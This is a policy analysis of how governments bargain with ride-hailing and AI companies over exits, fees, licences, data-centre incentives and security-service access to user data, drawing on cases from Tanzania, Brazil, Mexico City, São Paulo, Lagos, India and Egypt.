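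In an opinion piece in The Citizen, Amne Suedi, who runs an investment advisory firm, argues that Uber's exit shows a flaw in its business model. Suedi writes that a commission of 25 per cent is hard to justify in a low-income country, where drivers also pay for fuel, maintenance, mobile data and insurance, and that a company that cannot operate without it has a broken model. Uber's refusal to work at 15 per cent is some evidence for this, but Bolt flourished with the same model. The Chanzo has also reported protests by Bolt's Tanzanian drivers over its charges, so low pay continued after Uber left.

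Both readings overstate the cap's role. The cap explains the 2022 suspension well, but it contributed to the final exit mostly indirectly, by prompting an absence from which Uber never recovered. Uber also left Nigeria, Uganda and Ivory Coast within a year of leaving Tanzania, which suggests causes beyond one regulator.

The speed of the changes may have mattered as much as their content. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2026 report, argues that companies routinely invest in heavily regulated industries but shorten their commitments or stay out when rules change suddenly. LATRA cut the limit to 15 per cent, then raised it to 25 within ten months. Uber may have invested less in its return because it feared another reversal, though Bolt faced the same risk and kept expanding.

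### Meta's AI features in Brazil

In late June 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, introduced a privacy policy that allowed it to train AI models on Brazilians' public posts. On 2 July Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to suspend that part of the policy or pay 50,000 reais (about 9,000 dollars) a day. The ANPD's preliminary view was that Meta had told users too little, made it too hard to object and used children's data without proper safeguards.

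Meta stayed in Brazil, but on 17 July it announced that it would suspend the generative AI tools it already offered there while it talked to the authority. On 30 August the authority lifted its order in return for a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the form for objecting, and leave out the data of people under 18 until the authority reached a final decision. In October 2024 it launched its chatbot, Meta AI, in Brazil.

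Meta got most of what it wanted, because it could train on adults' public posts unless they objected, and few people fill in objection forms. The authority got notices that every user could see and a rule on children's data that nobody outside Meta can easily check. In September 2025 the government strengthened the authority's legal position by making it a full regulatory agency and having it enforce a new law on children's safety online.

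The suspension probably put little pressure on the authority, because Brazilians could still use ChatGPT and other chatbots when Meta's tools disappeared. But Meta also gave up almost no income by switching off a few AI tools, whereas a threat to close Facebook, which alone had about 100 million users in Brazil, would have been hard to believe. Bolt had done something similar when it kept its corporate clients and closed to everyone else. An AI company can divide its service much more finely, feature by feature and country by country, and restore it within hours.

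The clearest case from 2025 is in Europe. Under the licence for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models that Meta released that April, people living in the European Union and companies based there may not use its multimodal models (which handle images as well as text), though they may use products that others build with them. In 2024, in the same week as its suspension in Brazil, Meta had announced that it would withhold an earlier multimodal model from the Union, and had blamed unpredictable regulation. Meta gives these models away, so it lost no sales by withholding them. Otherwise, by the reasoning that applied to Uber in Tanzania, it should have been reluctant to stay out of such a large, rich market.

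### Switching costs and credibility

In *AI's Political Impact*, the World Bank makes a stronger claim about AI firms. It argues that a firm might credibly withdraw over unfavourable rules even if it never threatens to, because switching costs are substantial throughout the AI industry. The chapter's example is a business that has built its workflows around one provider and would find it difficult to move to another.

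The costs of switching providers fall on customers. They make a withdrawal more harmful to the country, which leaves the government worse off if talks fail, but they do not make leaving any better for the provider. They may make it worse, because customers who cannot easily switch will put up with higher prices, so the provider has more to lose by abandoning them. In Tanzania switching was easy. Passengers could install another app and, according to TechCabal, many drivers already worked for several. Uber had few customers left, so it had little to lose by leaving.

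The World Bank's conclusion still holds in a weaker form, because a government may give way even when it thinks withdrawal is unlikely. Suppose that a health ministry would lose 100 units of value if a model were withdrawn, and its officials see a one-in-ten chance that a new rule will drive the provider out. They would then drop the rule unless it was worth more than 10 units to them. The chapter also notes that officials may sometimes rely on the companies they regulate to explain the technology's abilities and risks, which would make it harder for them to judge the chance of withdrawal for themselves.

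How far this applies depends on who the provider's customers in the country are. A government that regulates consumer chatbots can risk the provider withdrawing, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok, but a ministry or bank that has built a service on one model is much more exposed. A data centre in the country would weaken the provider's bargaining position, as the obsolescing bargain predicts and the World Bank expects.

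An AI provider that objects to a price limit can make its service worse instead of leaving. A Tanzanian driver can see the commission on every trip, and drivers marched on LATRA's offices when the companies ignored the cap on commissions. A local firm that pays for an AI model by volume can check its bill just as easily, but it has more trouble telling whether the provider has switched to a smaller, cheaper model. A regulator that capped the price would also have to test the quality of the answers.

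A public body that buys AI services can use its contract to reduce the risk of withdrawal, regardless of the general law. The contract can require the provider to give several months' notice before withdrawing or replacing a model, and to supply copies of the body's data in a form that other suppliers can use. It can also require a trial run on another model before the service opens. Uber's passengers in Tanzania had no such contract and learned of the closure from a short message in the app, but most already had Bolt as an alternative.

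## Licences, fees and investment incentives

A platform that has outlasted a ban and won a dispute over prices may still be running a service that a court could rule illegal. A licence removes that risk, and in return a government can ask for money, trip records or compliance with rules. Granting legal status costs the treasury nothing, so even a poor city has something to bargain with. How much a government can demand depends on what the courts and police already let the company do without a licence.

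Mexico City, São Paulo, Lagos and India each made a version of this bargain between 2015 and 2025, as did Egypt in a 2018 law better known for its clause on user data. By contrast, governments that want AI data centres often pay companies to build them.

### Mexico City's levy

Before Mexico City legalised ride-hailing apps in July 2015, its innovation office brought together the companies, taxi unions and academics and sent the mayor ten recommendations. *Ride Fair* (Yanocha and Mason, 2019), a study of how four cities regulate ride-hailing, reports that only two of them shaped the final rules. The city classed the apps as private transport and left fares and the number of cars to the market. In return, each company had to register every year for 4,617.50 pesos (244 dollars) and pay 1.5 per cent of every fare into a public fund for taxis, mobility and pedestrians. Drivers needed an annual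 permit, and their cars had to be worth at least 200,000 pesos (about 10,600 dollars).

A company needs only its total fares, which it already records, to work out the levy. Joshi and colleagues report that the levy had raised about 15 million dollars by late 2019. At first the money went into a fund that the city government could not draw on. Later the city used it to give taxi drivers 5,000 dollars towards each hybrid they bought, so the apps were helping to modernise their competitors. If the city spent all 15 million dollars on hybrids, it would replace 3,000 taxis, about 2 per cent of the legal fleet.

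It is hard to tell whether 15 million was the right amount. It corresponds to a billion dollars in fares over four years, or about 4 dollars a ride if passengers took 175,000 rides a day throughout, the daily figure Joshi and colleagues give. But that is only about two rides a day for each of Uber's 83,000 drivers. If the true number was much higher, the companies paid too little.

Trip data would have settled the question. The city had the authority to collect it from 2015 but did not issue detailed requirements until October 2019. These covered individual trips, driver pay and collisions, and the city also began to require every driver and vehicle to be registered. By then the companies had held their legal status for four years, and the city could hardly refuse to renew it without putting tens of thousands of drivers out of work. The city had also enforced the 2015 rules weakly. Yanocha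 and Mason found no explicit penalties beyond vehicle inspections, and UberPool kept running after the city banned shared rides in 2017.

### São Paulo's road credits

São Paulo's bargain with ride-hailing platforms began in October 2015, when its councillors voted 43 to 3 to ban the service. The bill came from Adilson Amadeu, a councillor who spoke for the taxi drivers. The main account of what followed is a chapter in *Urban Transport in the Sharing Economy Era*, a collection from the Argentine think tank CIPPEC. The account is favourable, and one of its authors was the city's secretary for urban development during these events.

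The mayor, Fernando Haddad, wanted to regulate the apps instead. In February 2016 a state court allowed Uber to keep operating despite the ban, so without a deal the city would have had the cars on its roads but no income from them. The council never voted on Haddad's bill, and in May, in an election year, he issued the rules by decree. To calm the taxi drivers, the city offered 5,000 more taxi licences and let taxis use the bus lanes.

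Haddad's team borrowed the design from the way São Paulo charges property developers. A developer who builds above a basic density pays the city for the extra floor area, because public money provided the streets that make it valuable. Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Decreto nº 56.981, de 10 de maio de 2016* (2016) applies the same idea to roads. A company first obtains accreditation from the city. Each kilometre its cars drive while providing the service uses up a credit, and the company pays for the day's credits within two working days. A company that fails to pay loses its authorisation until it does. Yanocha and Mason instead describe companies buying credits in advance. They also say that companies pay for empty kilometres, whereas Joshi and colleagues say that only kilometres with a passenger count.

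A committee of three municipal secretaries and the head of the city's investment agency set the price, without having to go back to the council. The price started at ten centavos a kilometre, which the city calculated by dividing the cost of road maintenance by the distance driven on its roads. The committee also set a target for total distance, initially the distance 5,000 taxis would drive, and could raise the price if the apps came close to it.

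From 2017 the committee also multiplied the price by a factor for each kind of ride it wanted to encourage. The factor was 0.7 on Sundays, 0.7 between 10 a.m. and 5 p.m., and 0.1 when a woman was driving. In October 2022 the committee dropped these factors and set a flat price of 12 centavos.

The table applies each set of rules to an UberX ride taken on a Sunday morning in October 2025. According to the receipt (Uber, 2025), the passenger paid 36.06 reais for 12.03 kilometres. The driver received 21.64 reais and Uber received 14.42, which includes taxes.

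| Rule | Price per km (reais) | Cost of the ride to the company (reais) |
|---|---|---|
| São Paulo, starting price of 2016 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| São Paulo, with the Sunday and daytime factors of 2017 | 0.049 | 0.59 |
| The same, with a woman driving | 0.0049 | 0.06 |
| São Paulo, flat price of 2022 | 0.12 | 1.44 |
| Mexico City's levy, 1.5 per cent of the fare | None | 0.54 |

At the flat price, São Paulo's credits cost 4 per cent of the fare and a tenth of Uber's share. If high demand doubled the fare, the credits would still cost 1.44, while Mexico City's levy would double. São Paulo therefore charges for road use, while Mexico City charges for the company's sales.

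### The data clause

The decree also requires companies to give the city the start and end of each trip, its route, length and duration, the passenger's waiting time, each component of the price, the passenger's rating and the driver's identity. The city must keep passengers' personal data confidential. Another article lets the companies supply, free of charge, the equipment and software that officials use to inspect them.

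The city needed these records to check its discounts, because a company's total distance doesn't show how much was driven on Sundays or by women. Yet city staff told Yanocha and Mason that each company was reporting only its total kilometres per day, and that they were still negotiating over the rest. Uber had sued over the reporting obligation, citing privacy. The committee had promised regular reports on how the system was working but published none. When CIPPEC's researchers asked for them, the city refused, apparently because of Uber's lawsuit.

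### What São Paulo collected and checked

The credits brought in 85 million reais in 2017, while the city had budgeted for 48 million. Revenue was about 94 million in 2019 and more than 200 million in 2021, according to CPI dos Aplicativos' *Relatório Final*, the 2022 report of a city council inquiry into the apps. Amadeu, who wrote the 2015 ban, chaired the inquiry, so its accusations call for more caution than its documents do.

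Its most useful finding is that no office verified the kilometres the companies declared. The transport and finance secretariats each told the councillors that this was the other's job. The committee that set the price was supposed to meet every month, but it met twice in 2019 and once in 2020. The council's economists tried to recalculate what the companies owed but could not, because the companies had withheld some of the data and the discounts were too complicated.

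The inquiry also accused Uber and 99, the local company that Didi bought, of hiding drivers from the city to avoid paying. Officials had seized 2,600 cars whose drivers were missing from the municipal register, and Uber admitted a fault in its system. The inquiry estimated a loss of 16.8 million reais a year by assuming that each of these cars drove 200 kilometres a day and that the companies paid for none of it. But a driver's absence from the register does not prove that the company left that driver's kilometres out of its payments.

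The inquiry's own figures allow a rough check of the 200 million reais a year that the city received. Uber and 99 together carried more than 20 million rides a month, so the payments averaged about 83 centavos a ride. At ten centavos a kilometre, that covers about eight kilometres, a plausible length for a city ride. The inquiry also reported that at least 310,000 cars were on the road each day, each driving more than 200 kilometres. Those figures imply payments of over 2 billion reais a year, eleven times what the city received, but combined with the ride count they also imply that each car carried only about two passengers a day. The ride count is easier to believe, and on that basis there is no sign of large-scale evasion.

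The 2022 flat price came with a new requirement that companies send the city an independent auditor's report on their payments every year. An earlier rule had also required outside audits, but the committee dropped it. The committee gave up its incentives for women drivers and off-peak rides in exchange for a bill that an auditor can check. It also let the charge fall behind inflation, since ten centavos in 2016 were equivalent to about 13.5 centavos in 2022.

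The city had much more trouble with its ordinary tax on services. Uber paid about 82 million reais a year of it until May 2021, when it moved its registered office to Osasco, a neighbouring city with a lower rate. 99 moved as well. Both later announced that they would return, and the inquiry took the credit, but they were probably responding to São Paulo's cut in the rate for such companies from 5 per cent to 2. The road charge continued throughout because it depended on where the rides took place, not on where the companies had their offices.

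### The rules in 2026

Ten years after the decree, the committee still works under it, and its latest dispute with Uber is about motorcycle taxis. On 15 July it refused to accredit Uber for the service because the company had not proved that it had accident insurance for passengers, according to the committee's minutes, CMUV's *Ata da 10ª Reunião Extraordinária do Comitê Municipal de Uso do Viário* (2026). The certificate Uber sent was unsigned and came without the policy.

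The committee had already fined Uber 500,000 reais for running motorcycle rides for ten days in May 2025. After the city passed a law on the service that December, the committee found fault with Uber's application because the company had accepted the local rules only with reservations and had not paid the fee. On 12 May 2026 the committee accredited Uber, but a court ruled in the city's favour later that day, so the committee annulled its decision, as CMUV's *Ata da 57ª Reunião Ordinária* records.

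In 2016 the courts had already let Uber run its cars, so the city had little to withhold. With a new service, the city can withhold approval that the company wants and does not yet have. But the courts still limit the city. Its July refusal came after an interim order in a constitutional case gave it fifteen days to reconsider the application.

### Lagos and India

Lagos initially asked for much higher fees. Under the state government's 2020 rules, a company with more than 1,000 drivers was to pay 25 million naira (about 65,000 dollars) for a licence and 10 million naira for each yearly renewal, with lower fees for smaller companies. The state also wanted 10 per cent of every fare. After talks with the companies that August, it cut the licence fees by a fifth and replaced the percentage with a flat fee of 20 naira a ride, to be spent on roads.

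The change to the levy mattered far more than the discount on the licence. A hypothetical company with a million rides a year at 2,000 naira each would owe 200 million naira under a 10 per cent levy, but only 20 million under the flat levy of 20 naira a ride. The cheaper licence would save it another 5 million. Lagos established that the companies needed a licence, but the company in this example keeps nine tenths of what the percentage levy would have taken. Inflation also reduces the value of a flat levy. Twenty naira was worth about 5 US cents in 2020 and little more than one cent by 2025.

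India charged platforms little but regulated them in detail. A 2019 amendment to its motor vehicles law recognised ride-hailing platforms as a category, and in November 2020 the transport ministry issued guidelines for licensing them. The licence cost 500,000 rupees, under 7,000 dollars, plus a refundable deposit that rose with the size of the fleet. The guidelines required companies to give drivers at least 80 per cent of each fare, limit prices at busy times to one and a half times the base fare, and keep their data on servers in India. States could add a charge of up to 2 per cent of the fare, which on the São Paulo ride would come to 72 centavos.

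Revised guidelines issued in July 2025 raised the limit on fares at busy times to twice the base fare and allowed private motorcycles to carry passengers in states that agree. Drivers who own their vehicle still receive at least 80 per cent of the fare. The ministry can only recommend these terms because the states control licensing. It asked them to adopt the new guidelines within three months, but a platform's obligations depend on where it operates.

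Platforms have also found a way round the 80 per cent rule, which limits the company's share of a fare. In 2025 Uber stopped taking commission from drivers of three-wheeled taxis in India and charged them a flat subscription instead, as some local competitors already did. Because Uber takes no share of these fares, the limit does not affect what it charges these drivers.

### Why the fees lasted

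All these governments charged a fee that the company could compute from its own records, which is the main reason cities with few inspectors collected anything. São Paulo received this income for years while nobody checked it. This system relies on the company to report the right amount, but a yearly audit at the company's expense is a cheap remedy.

The evidence is against crediting successful deals to a single office with the authority to make and enforce them. São Paulo had one body to set the price but none to verify the payments. Tanzania had a single regulator with power over fares and licences, yet its dispute with Uber still lasted nine months.

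Preparation mattered more. São Paulo already charged developers for building rights, and it had an investment agency that could design the scheme and a new mobility laboratory to handle the data. Its officials could therefore present and justify a price soon after the court let Uber continue. CIPPEC's chapter makes the same point, and it was written by people close to the events, which is an advantage here.

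The fees were also small. São Paulo's credits cost Uber about a tenth of its share of a ride, whereas the order that drove Uber out of Tanzania in 2022 took 40 per cent of its commission. The companies in São Paulo went to court over the higher rates for large firms, driver registration and data sharing, but they largely paid the basic charge, though Uber sometimes paid late. Lagos reached an agreement only after it cut its levy to around 1 per cent of a typical fare. A modest charge seems to last when it falls on something the company already counts and cannot move elsewhere, but companies fight rules that expose their data or limit their growth, even when those rules cost them little.

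### Governments that pay AI companies to come

An AI provider that sells subscriptions from abroad rarely needs a licence, so a government cannot offer it legal status in return for concessions. When a provider does want something from the country, it is usually land and electricity for a data centre, which many governments are competing to supply.

In its February 2026 budget, India offered foreign companies a tax holiday until 2047 on cloud services sold worldwide from data centres in India. They must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. The reseller and the Indian company that runs the data centre both pay tax as usual. If the data-centre company belongs to the same group as the foreign company, the tax office will accept a declared profit of 15 per cent of its costs. On costs of 100, it would declare a profit of 15 and pay roughly 4 in tax, however much the foreign company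 earns from the computing.

Uzbekistan goes further in Karakalpakstan, a poor region in its west. Foreign investors who put at least 100 million dollars into AI and data-centre projects there pay no taxes or customs duties until 2040, and they buy electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year. For every cent above 5 that a kilowatt-hour costs to supply, the state loses almost 9 million dollars a year on that one customer. In return it gets construction work, a few permanent jobs and perhaps some computing for its own use.

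AI companies have also begun to approach governments with ready-made offers. Through OpenAI for Countries, a programme started in May 2025, OpenAI offers to help build data centres in partner countries, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and needs, and support local start-ups. The partners are to invest in OpenAI's wider network of data centres, most of it in the United States. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a rich Gulf state, where a group of companies is building a site in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt. Some governments go on to buy shares in the AI companies.

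Poorer countries get a different kind of partnership. In February 2026 Rwanda signed a three-year agreement with Anthropic that gives its health and education services, and its public-sector developers, training and access to the company's model Claude. Rwanda gets a useful service at little expense, and Anthropic builds nothing there that it would lose by leaving. If they later disagree about prices or data, Rwanda will have more at stake, because its public services could suffer and Anthropic would lose only a small customer.

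### Data centres, subscriptions and oil fields

A data centre looks like a natural case of the obsolescing bargain, for which oil concessions are the classic precedent. Saudi Arabia granted American companies a concession in 1933 on terms that favoured them, and by 1950 it was taking half the profits. In 1970 Libya ordered production cuts at Occidental, an American company that depended on Libyan oil for its European business. Occidental soon accepted a higher price and a higher tax rate, and the larger companies had to follow.

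But an oil field keeps its value when the company leaves, while a data centre keeps only part of its value. Suppose, with invented figures, that a data centre costs 1,000 to build, with 400 spent on the building and its power supply and 600 on chips. A company that leaves recovers a quarter of what it spent on the building and power supply and, after shipping and idle months, four fifths of what the chips are then worth. If it left straight after opening, it would lose 300 on the building and power supply and 120 on the chips. It would therefore accept up to 420 in extra taxes over the life of the site before leaving.

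After five years the chips are obsolete, and the company has to decide where to put the next 600. If the government raised taxes sharply in the second year, the new chips will probably go to another country. Oil companies also have to keep drilling, but a state that takes over an oil field still has the oil. A state that seizes a data centre gets ageing chips without the models, which the provider can delete or withhold. Data centres fit Vernon's account of mines less well than Kobrin's finding that companies keep their bargaining power where the technology keeps changing.

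A government's bargaining power also depends on whether it can sell the output without the company. After Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, the major companies kept that oil off the world market, and Iran's production collapsed. A data centre's customers belong to the provider, which can often move their work to computers in another country at short notice. The provider has more to lose if the site is large and electricity is scarce elsewhere, because a gigawatt of power with a grid connection takes years to replace. Abu Dhabi therefore has more bargaining power in this respect than a government that hosts a small site.

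With a subscription, by contrast, the customer is the one who cannot easily leave. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy from its email and other cloud services without warning, because of European Union sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week. No AI model was involved, but a ministry that runs a health line on a foreign model could lose access to the model just as quickly.

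The table compares four kinds of presence an AI provider can have in a country.

| Presence in the country | What the provider loses by leaving | What the government loses | Who has more leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions sold from abroad to individuals | Local sales | Little, if other chatbots are available | The government, if the market is large |
| A model that runs a public service | One contract | The service, until it can switch | The provider |
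| A data centre for foreign customers | The building, the power supply and some of the chips' value | Jobs, electricity sales and any tax | The government, between rounds of investment |
| A data centre that also runs public services | The same, plus the contract | The same, plus the services | Depends on who can replace the other sooner |

A data centre therefore gives a government leverage for a few years at a time, and only if the government keeps the means to use it, mainly taxes, electricity prices and permits. A tax holiday to 2040 or 2047 gives up control over taxes, and a long-term contract for cheap power at a fixed price gives up control over electricity prices. Investors ask for such promises because they fear the obsolescing bargain, so a government may have to make some concession to get the site built. It could still grant the tax relief for one generation of chips at a time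 and renew it when the company installs the next, or reserve part of the computing capacity for local universities and public bodies before construction starts.

For providers that build nothing in a country, the nearest equivalent to São Paulo's road charge is a tax on sales to local customers, which a company can't avoid by moving its office. Indonesia's tax office already appoints foreign digital companies to collect value-added tax from their Indonesian customers, and it added OpenAI in late 2025. Each company calculates the tax from its own sales records, just as Uber counts its own kilometres, so the tax office will need some way to check those records.

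## Government demands for user data

Security services want to know who travelled where, and ride-hailing platforms keep those records. Egypt asked for them before it had any law on ride-hailing, and in 2018 it required platforms to hand them over in order to operate legally. It also tried to require platforms to store or process data inside the country (data localisation). Parliament dropped that demand, but security agencies gained the right to obtain passengers' records on request, without a judge's approval.

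### The requests to Uber and Careem

Uber opened in Cairo in November 2014, and Careem arrived at about the same time. By 2017 the city ranked third by rides in Uber's Europe and Middle East region, after London and Paris. Neither company had a licence, because no law provided for one.

Declan Walsh reported in the New York Times in June 2017 that Egyptian ministers had asked Uber in late 2016 for access to "heaven", its in-house software that shows every customer, driver and trip on a live map. Uber refused. It had faced a backlash in 2014 after the public learned that staff had used the same software, then called "God view", to follow a reporter. A spokesman confirmed that data-sharing had come up in talks with ministers and said Uber had never given any government live access to riders' data.

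Military intelligence invited Careem's managers to two meetings at its Cairo headquarters. An unnamed ride-hailing official with direct knowledge of the talks told Walsh that a general had proposed a deal. A company controlled by the military would take 5 per cent of Careem's Egyptian subsidiary and host its servers. In return, it would help Careem negotiate with the authorities. According to the official, the general said, "Information is power, and we need it." The official also produced an internal Careem memo setting out the terms, which is stronger evidence than a recollection alone. Careem's chief executive, Mudassir Sheikha, attended the second meeting in January 2017. He did not dispute that it took place but called it ordinary lobbying, and he denied that anyone had asked for live information. Careem says the proposal went nowhere, which does not establish who dropped it.

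Careem may have listened to the offer for longer than Uber because Egypt provided about half of Careem's business, while Uber had dozens of other countries and a reputation to repair in the United States. The offer also fits the idea that a platform's trip records can be worth more to a ruler than the taxes it pays.

### The court ban and the bill

Walsh reported that the government already had a draft law that would give it the data without the companies' consent. The bill would have required the companies to keep their servers in Egypt and link their data to "relevant bodies" of the state.

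Forty-two taxi drivers had sued in the administrative court, arguing that Uber and Careem were illegally using private cars as taxis. On 20 March 2018 the court ordered the government to suspend the two services, and the cabinet sent the draft bill to parliament the next day. The companies had been able to operate without a law, but now they risked closure unless parliament passed one or a higher court ruled in their favour.

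On 7 April 2018 the Cairo Court of Urgent Matters paused Egypt's ban on Uber and Careem while the companies appealed (Africanews, *Egyptian court suspends ban on Uber and Careem*, 2018). Legal Agenda, a legal research organisation, argues that the court had no authority to intervene because the constitution reserves such disputes for the administrative courts. It adds that the government had for years used the urgent matters court to bypass them. The top administrative court overturned the ban for good in February 2019. According to Business Recorder, both services kept operating throughout.

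The government did not want the companies to stop operating either. In September 2017, President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi met Uber's representatives in New York and asked them to move into collective transport, and the following month Uber announced a $20 million support centre in Egypt. Closing the service would have driven away an investor the president had courted, so the ban put pressure on the companies mainly because a court had imposed it.

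### The Council of State's objections

Article 9 of the bill required licensed companies to link their databases electronically to "the competent bodies", which it did not name. Article 10 required them to keep their servers in Egypt and to protect their databases as needed for national security.

The Council of State, which reviews bills, considered the data link unconstitutional. Article 57 of Egypt's constitution allows officials to monitor communications only with a reasoned court order, for a limited time and in cases the law defines. The bill required no court order and set no time limit. *What were the objections of the Council of State*, from the Egyptian business newsletter Enterprise, reports the government's answer that users would give up the right themselves by accepting terms that included the data articles. This is a poor argument, because someone who lets Uber follow a trip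 so that a driver can find them has not agreed to let the police follow it too. If the law put the same clause into every app's terms, people could refuse only by not using ride-hailing apps.

In Egypt Today's *Uber and Careem* (2018), the chairman of parliament's transport committee defended government access to user data by asking why Egyptians should trust foreign companies with their information but not their own state. One answer is that the state, unlike Uber, can arrest passengers.

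The Council also objected that the bill left nearly every detail to ministers. Legal Agenda expected this to produce constant negotiation, in which officials could grant the companies favours by decree and withdraw them later. Parliament was already reconsidering two parts of the bill in April. Lotfi reported in *Parliament discusses disclosure ride-hailing app users’ information to authorities* that deputies were waiting for the security agencies to say whether Articles 9 and 10 should stay. Enterprise reported that a sub-committee of the heads of the technology, transport and national security committees then replaced the permanent link with a duty to hand over data on request.

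### The draft and the final law

Parliament passed the law on 7 May 2018 and the president ratified it in June. Some reports of the vote, including one by Enterprise, wrongly said that the data articles had not changed. Enterprise corrected its report a day later in *Ride-hailing Apps Act is a step forward for region’s ride-sharing industry* (2018), which relies on Uber's general manager in Egypt, Abdellatif Waked, for its account of the changes. The table compares the March bill with the law.

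| Subject | Bill of March 2018 | Law of May 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| How agencies get the data | A permanent electronic link to the companies' databases | The companies hand data over on request |
| Approval by a judge or prosecutor | Not required | Not required |
| Location of servers | In Egypt | No rule |
| How long companies must keep records | No period in the two data articles | 180 days |
| Five-year company licence | Up to 10 million pounds | Up to 30 million pounds (1.7 million dollars) |
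| Taxis | Companies must include them, under guidelines the government could impose | Companies must include them, under a plan each writes itself |
| Extra tax on drivers' vehicles | 25 per cent | 25 per cent |

The companies' main gain was the end of the live link. Under the law an agency has to request data, so company staff see each request and can question one that covers too many people. Because the companies have no servers in Cairo, officials also cannot take the records from a machine room there. Waked said that Uber had persuaded legislators that cloud storage was safer. *Uber and Careem Law* (2019), a briefing by the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy, attributes the end of the live link to the Council of State's review. Uber and the Council of State were pressing parliament at the same time, so their influence is hard to separate.

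On 29 March Uber's public policy associate, Rana Kortam, told the parliamentary committee that agencies should need a judicial order to obtain user data, but the law contains no such condition. Its 180-day retention rule also makes requests more useful, because an agency without a live feed can only look back as far as the company's records go. The rule was a small burden for Uber, which keeps trip histories for its customers anyway.

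A company that fails to share its database as required faces a fine of 500,000 to 5 million pounds and may lose its licence, according to Enterprise's *Parliament looks to smother ride-hailing in the baby crib*. For a company of Uber's size, losing the licence is a much more serious threat than the fine.

The fee tripled at the last minute, but it was still small for Uber. Oxford Business Group's *Testing ground* counts 90,000 regular Uber drivers in Egypt in late 2018. Spread across those drivers over five years, the full 30 million pounds comes to about 67 pounds per driver a year, less than four dollars. Swvl, an Egyptian start-up that Enterprise expected the law to hurt, had just raised 8 million dollars, a local record, and the full fee would have taken a fifth of it.

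### Uber's welcome and the critics

Uber called the law "a major step forward" and praised Egypt for passing "progressive regulations", according to Rohan (2018), *Egypt approves law to govern popular ride-hailing apps*, and other press reports. Careem called it a remarkable step for Egypt and the region. The companies had reason to be pleased, because the law promised to end the threat of closure and they could still truthfully say that they gave no government live access.

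Human rights groups judged the law by the powers it gave security agencies. Shortly before the vote, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation, had criticised the bill mainly because a direct link to the companies' data would leave them no way to monitor how the government used it. EFF added that the link would make data breaches more dangerous, weeks after Careem had admitted that hackers had broken into its databases. The final law addressed these objections, but not EFF's other point, that an independent body should approve each request beforehand, as European courts require. Privacy International's *Egypt requires ride-hailing services to disclose passenger information* also reports advocates' concern that the legal standard was weak.

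Opposition deputies tried to fix this in parliament. Dawn's *Controversial bill on ride-sharing apps approved in Egypt* (2018) reports that members of the "25-30" grouping asked for a clause requiring the prosecution's permission before a company handed over anyone's data. The minister for parliamentary affairs assured them that officials would apply the law in line with the criminal code and the constitution, which already regulate access to private information. If so, the clause would have placed no new limit on the government, but the government still declined to add it.

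The Intercept's *Egypt's Repressive Government Could Soon Have Easy Access to Uber's Data* points out that Egypt could already request records held abroad for criminal cases under a treaty with the United States. Such requests are slow, but they require suspicion of a particular person. Critics feared that agencies would use the quicker access proposed in the bill against people who had committed no violent crime. Egyptian police had used the dating app Grindr to entrap men in 2015, and Egyptians had gone to prison for posts on Facebook. An EFF director urged the companies to leave Egypt if the bill passed, but neither company left.

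Defenders of the law, and some of its critics, noted that the state could already track people through their phones. Ramy Raoof of the Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights told The Intercept that the authorities could see the location and movements of anyone with a local SIM card. If so, the law did not create mass surveillance in Egypt.

Ride-hailing data probably extended the state's ability to track people. A phone network usually places someone within range of a mast, while a ride record gives the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, the name on the account and how the passenger paid. Experts Walsh consulted said that software like "heaven" would also let agencies follow several members of a group at once and analyse a person's travel patterns. Military intelligence evidently valued the data, because it offered to help Careem with the rest of the government in exchange for it.

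### From the law to the decree

The law left the details to regulations, and companies' servers became an issue again. In January 2019, talks between Uber and the government broke down over whether the regulations should require companies to keep their data in Egypt and let security agencies obtain it, according to the news site Mada Masr, which TIMEP cites.

In the same month Uber's app stopped working properly for many people in Cairo, and nobody has established why. Drivers resorted to virtual private networks to use it. A source close to Uber said the government was blocking the app to gain access to its customer data, according to Egyptian Streets' *Is Uber Blocked in Egypt?* (2019). Mada Masr traced the fault to the mobile operator owned by the state telecoms company, but customers of other operators had problems too. Enterprise's *Something is happening with Uber in Egypt* (2019) suggested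 a technical fault, or a dispute over a proposed levy of 2 to 5 pounds a ride.

If the government was responsible for the disruption to Uber's app, it had found a way to make the company lose money without depriving Cairo of rides. Careem had also refused to share its data, but its app worked normally, and Uber's passengers switched to it. The government could not have repeated this so easily after Uber bought Careem.

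The cabinet approved the regulations in September 2019, fifteen months after the president ratified the law. According to Egyptian Streets' *New Egyptian Law Requires Access to Customer Data From Careem, Uber* (2019), Decree 2180 of 2019 required companies to give customer data to the transport ministry on request and keep a log of all rides for six months. Reports of the decree mention no duty to keep servers in Egypt, so the companies seem to have kept that concession.

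Licensing moved slowly. The law gave companies six months to comply, but Uber applied for its licence only in November 2020, according to Enterprise's *Uber applies for license under ride-hailing legislation* (2020). By then it had operated in Egypt for six years. Some companies still had no licence in July 2026, when the transport minister complained to the media regulator about their advertising and the regulator barred the ads, the newspaper El Watan (2026) reported.

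### Why the security services did better than the transport ministry

Egypt's transport ministry took years to license the largest ride-hailing company in the market. The security services can now legally obtain any passenger's trip records without going to a judge. That is most of what they had wanted from the start, though they did not get access to the live map of rides.

Part of the explanation is that a demand for data needs little regulatory capacity. An official who asks for one passenger's trips knows at once whether the company has answered, whereas a state needs many more staff to check fares, insurance or panic buttons. Uber's lawsuit held up São Paulo's effort to get trip data for supervising the companies for years. In Egypt the companies lobbied over the data clause, but a parliament full of the president's supporters was unlikely to reject it.

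The Egyptian case has limits as evidence. The court ban that taxi drivers won made the companies keen for any law, which may partly explain the security services' success. There are also no public figures on how often Egyptian agencies have used their legal power to request passengers' records since 2018, or how often the companies complied.

### What an AI provider holds

Ride records show where someone went, while conversations with a chatbot can show what they are worried about, from an illness to a dispute with an employer or an opinion about the president. An AI provider typically holds the user's email address or phone number, payment details, conversations, uploaded files and technical records such as the device's internet address. Some chatbots also store notes about the user for later conversations.

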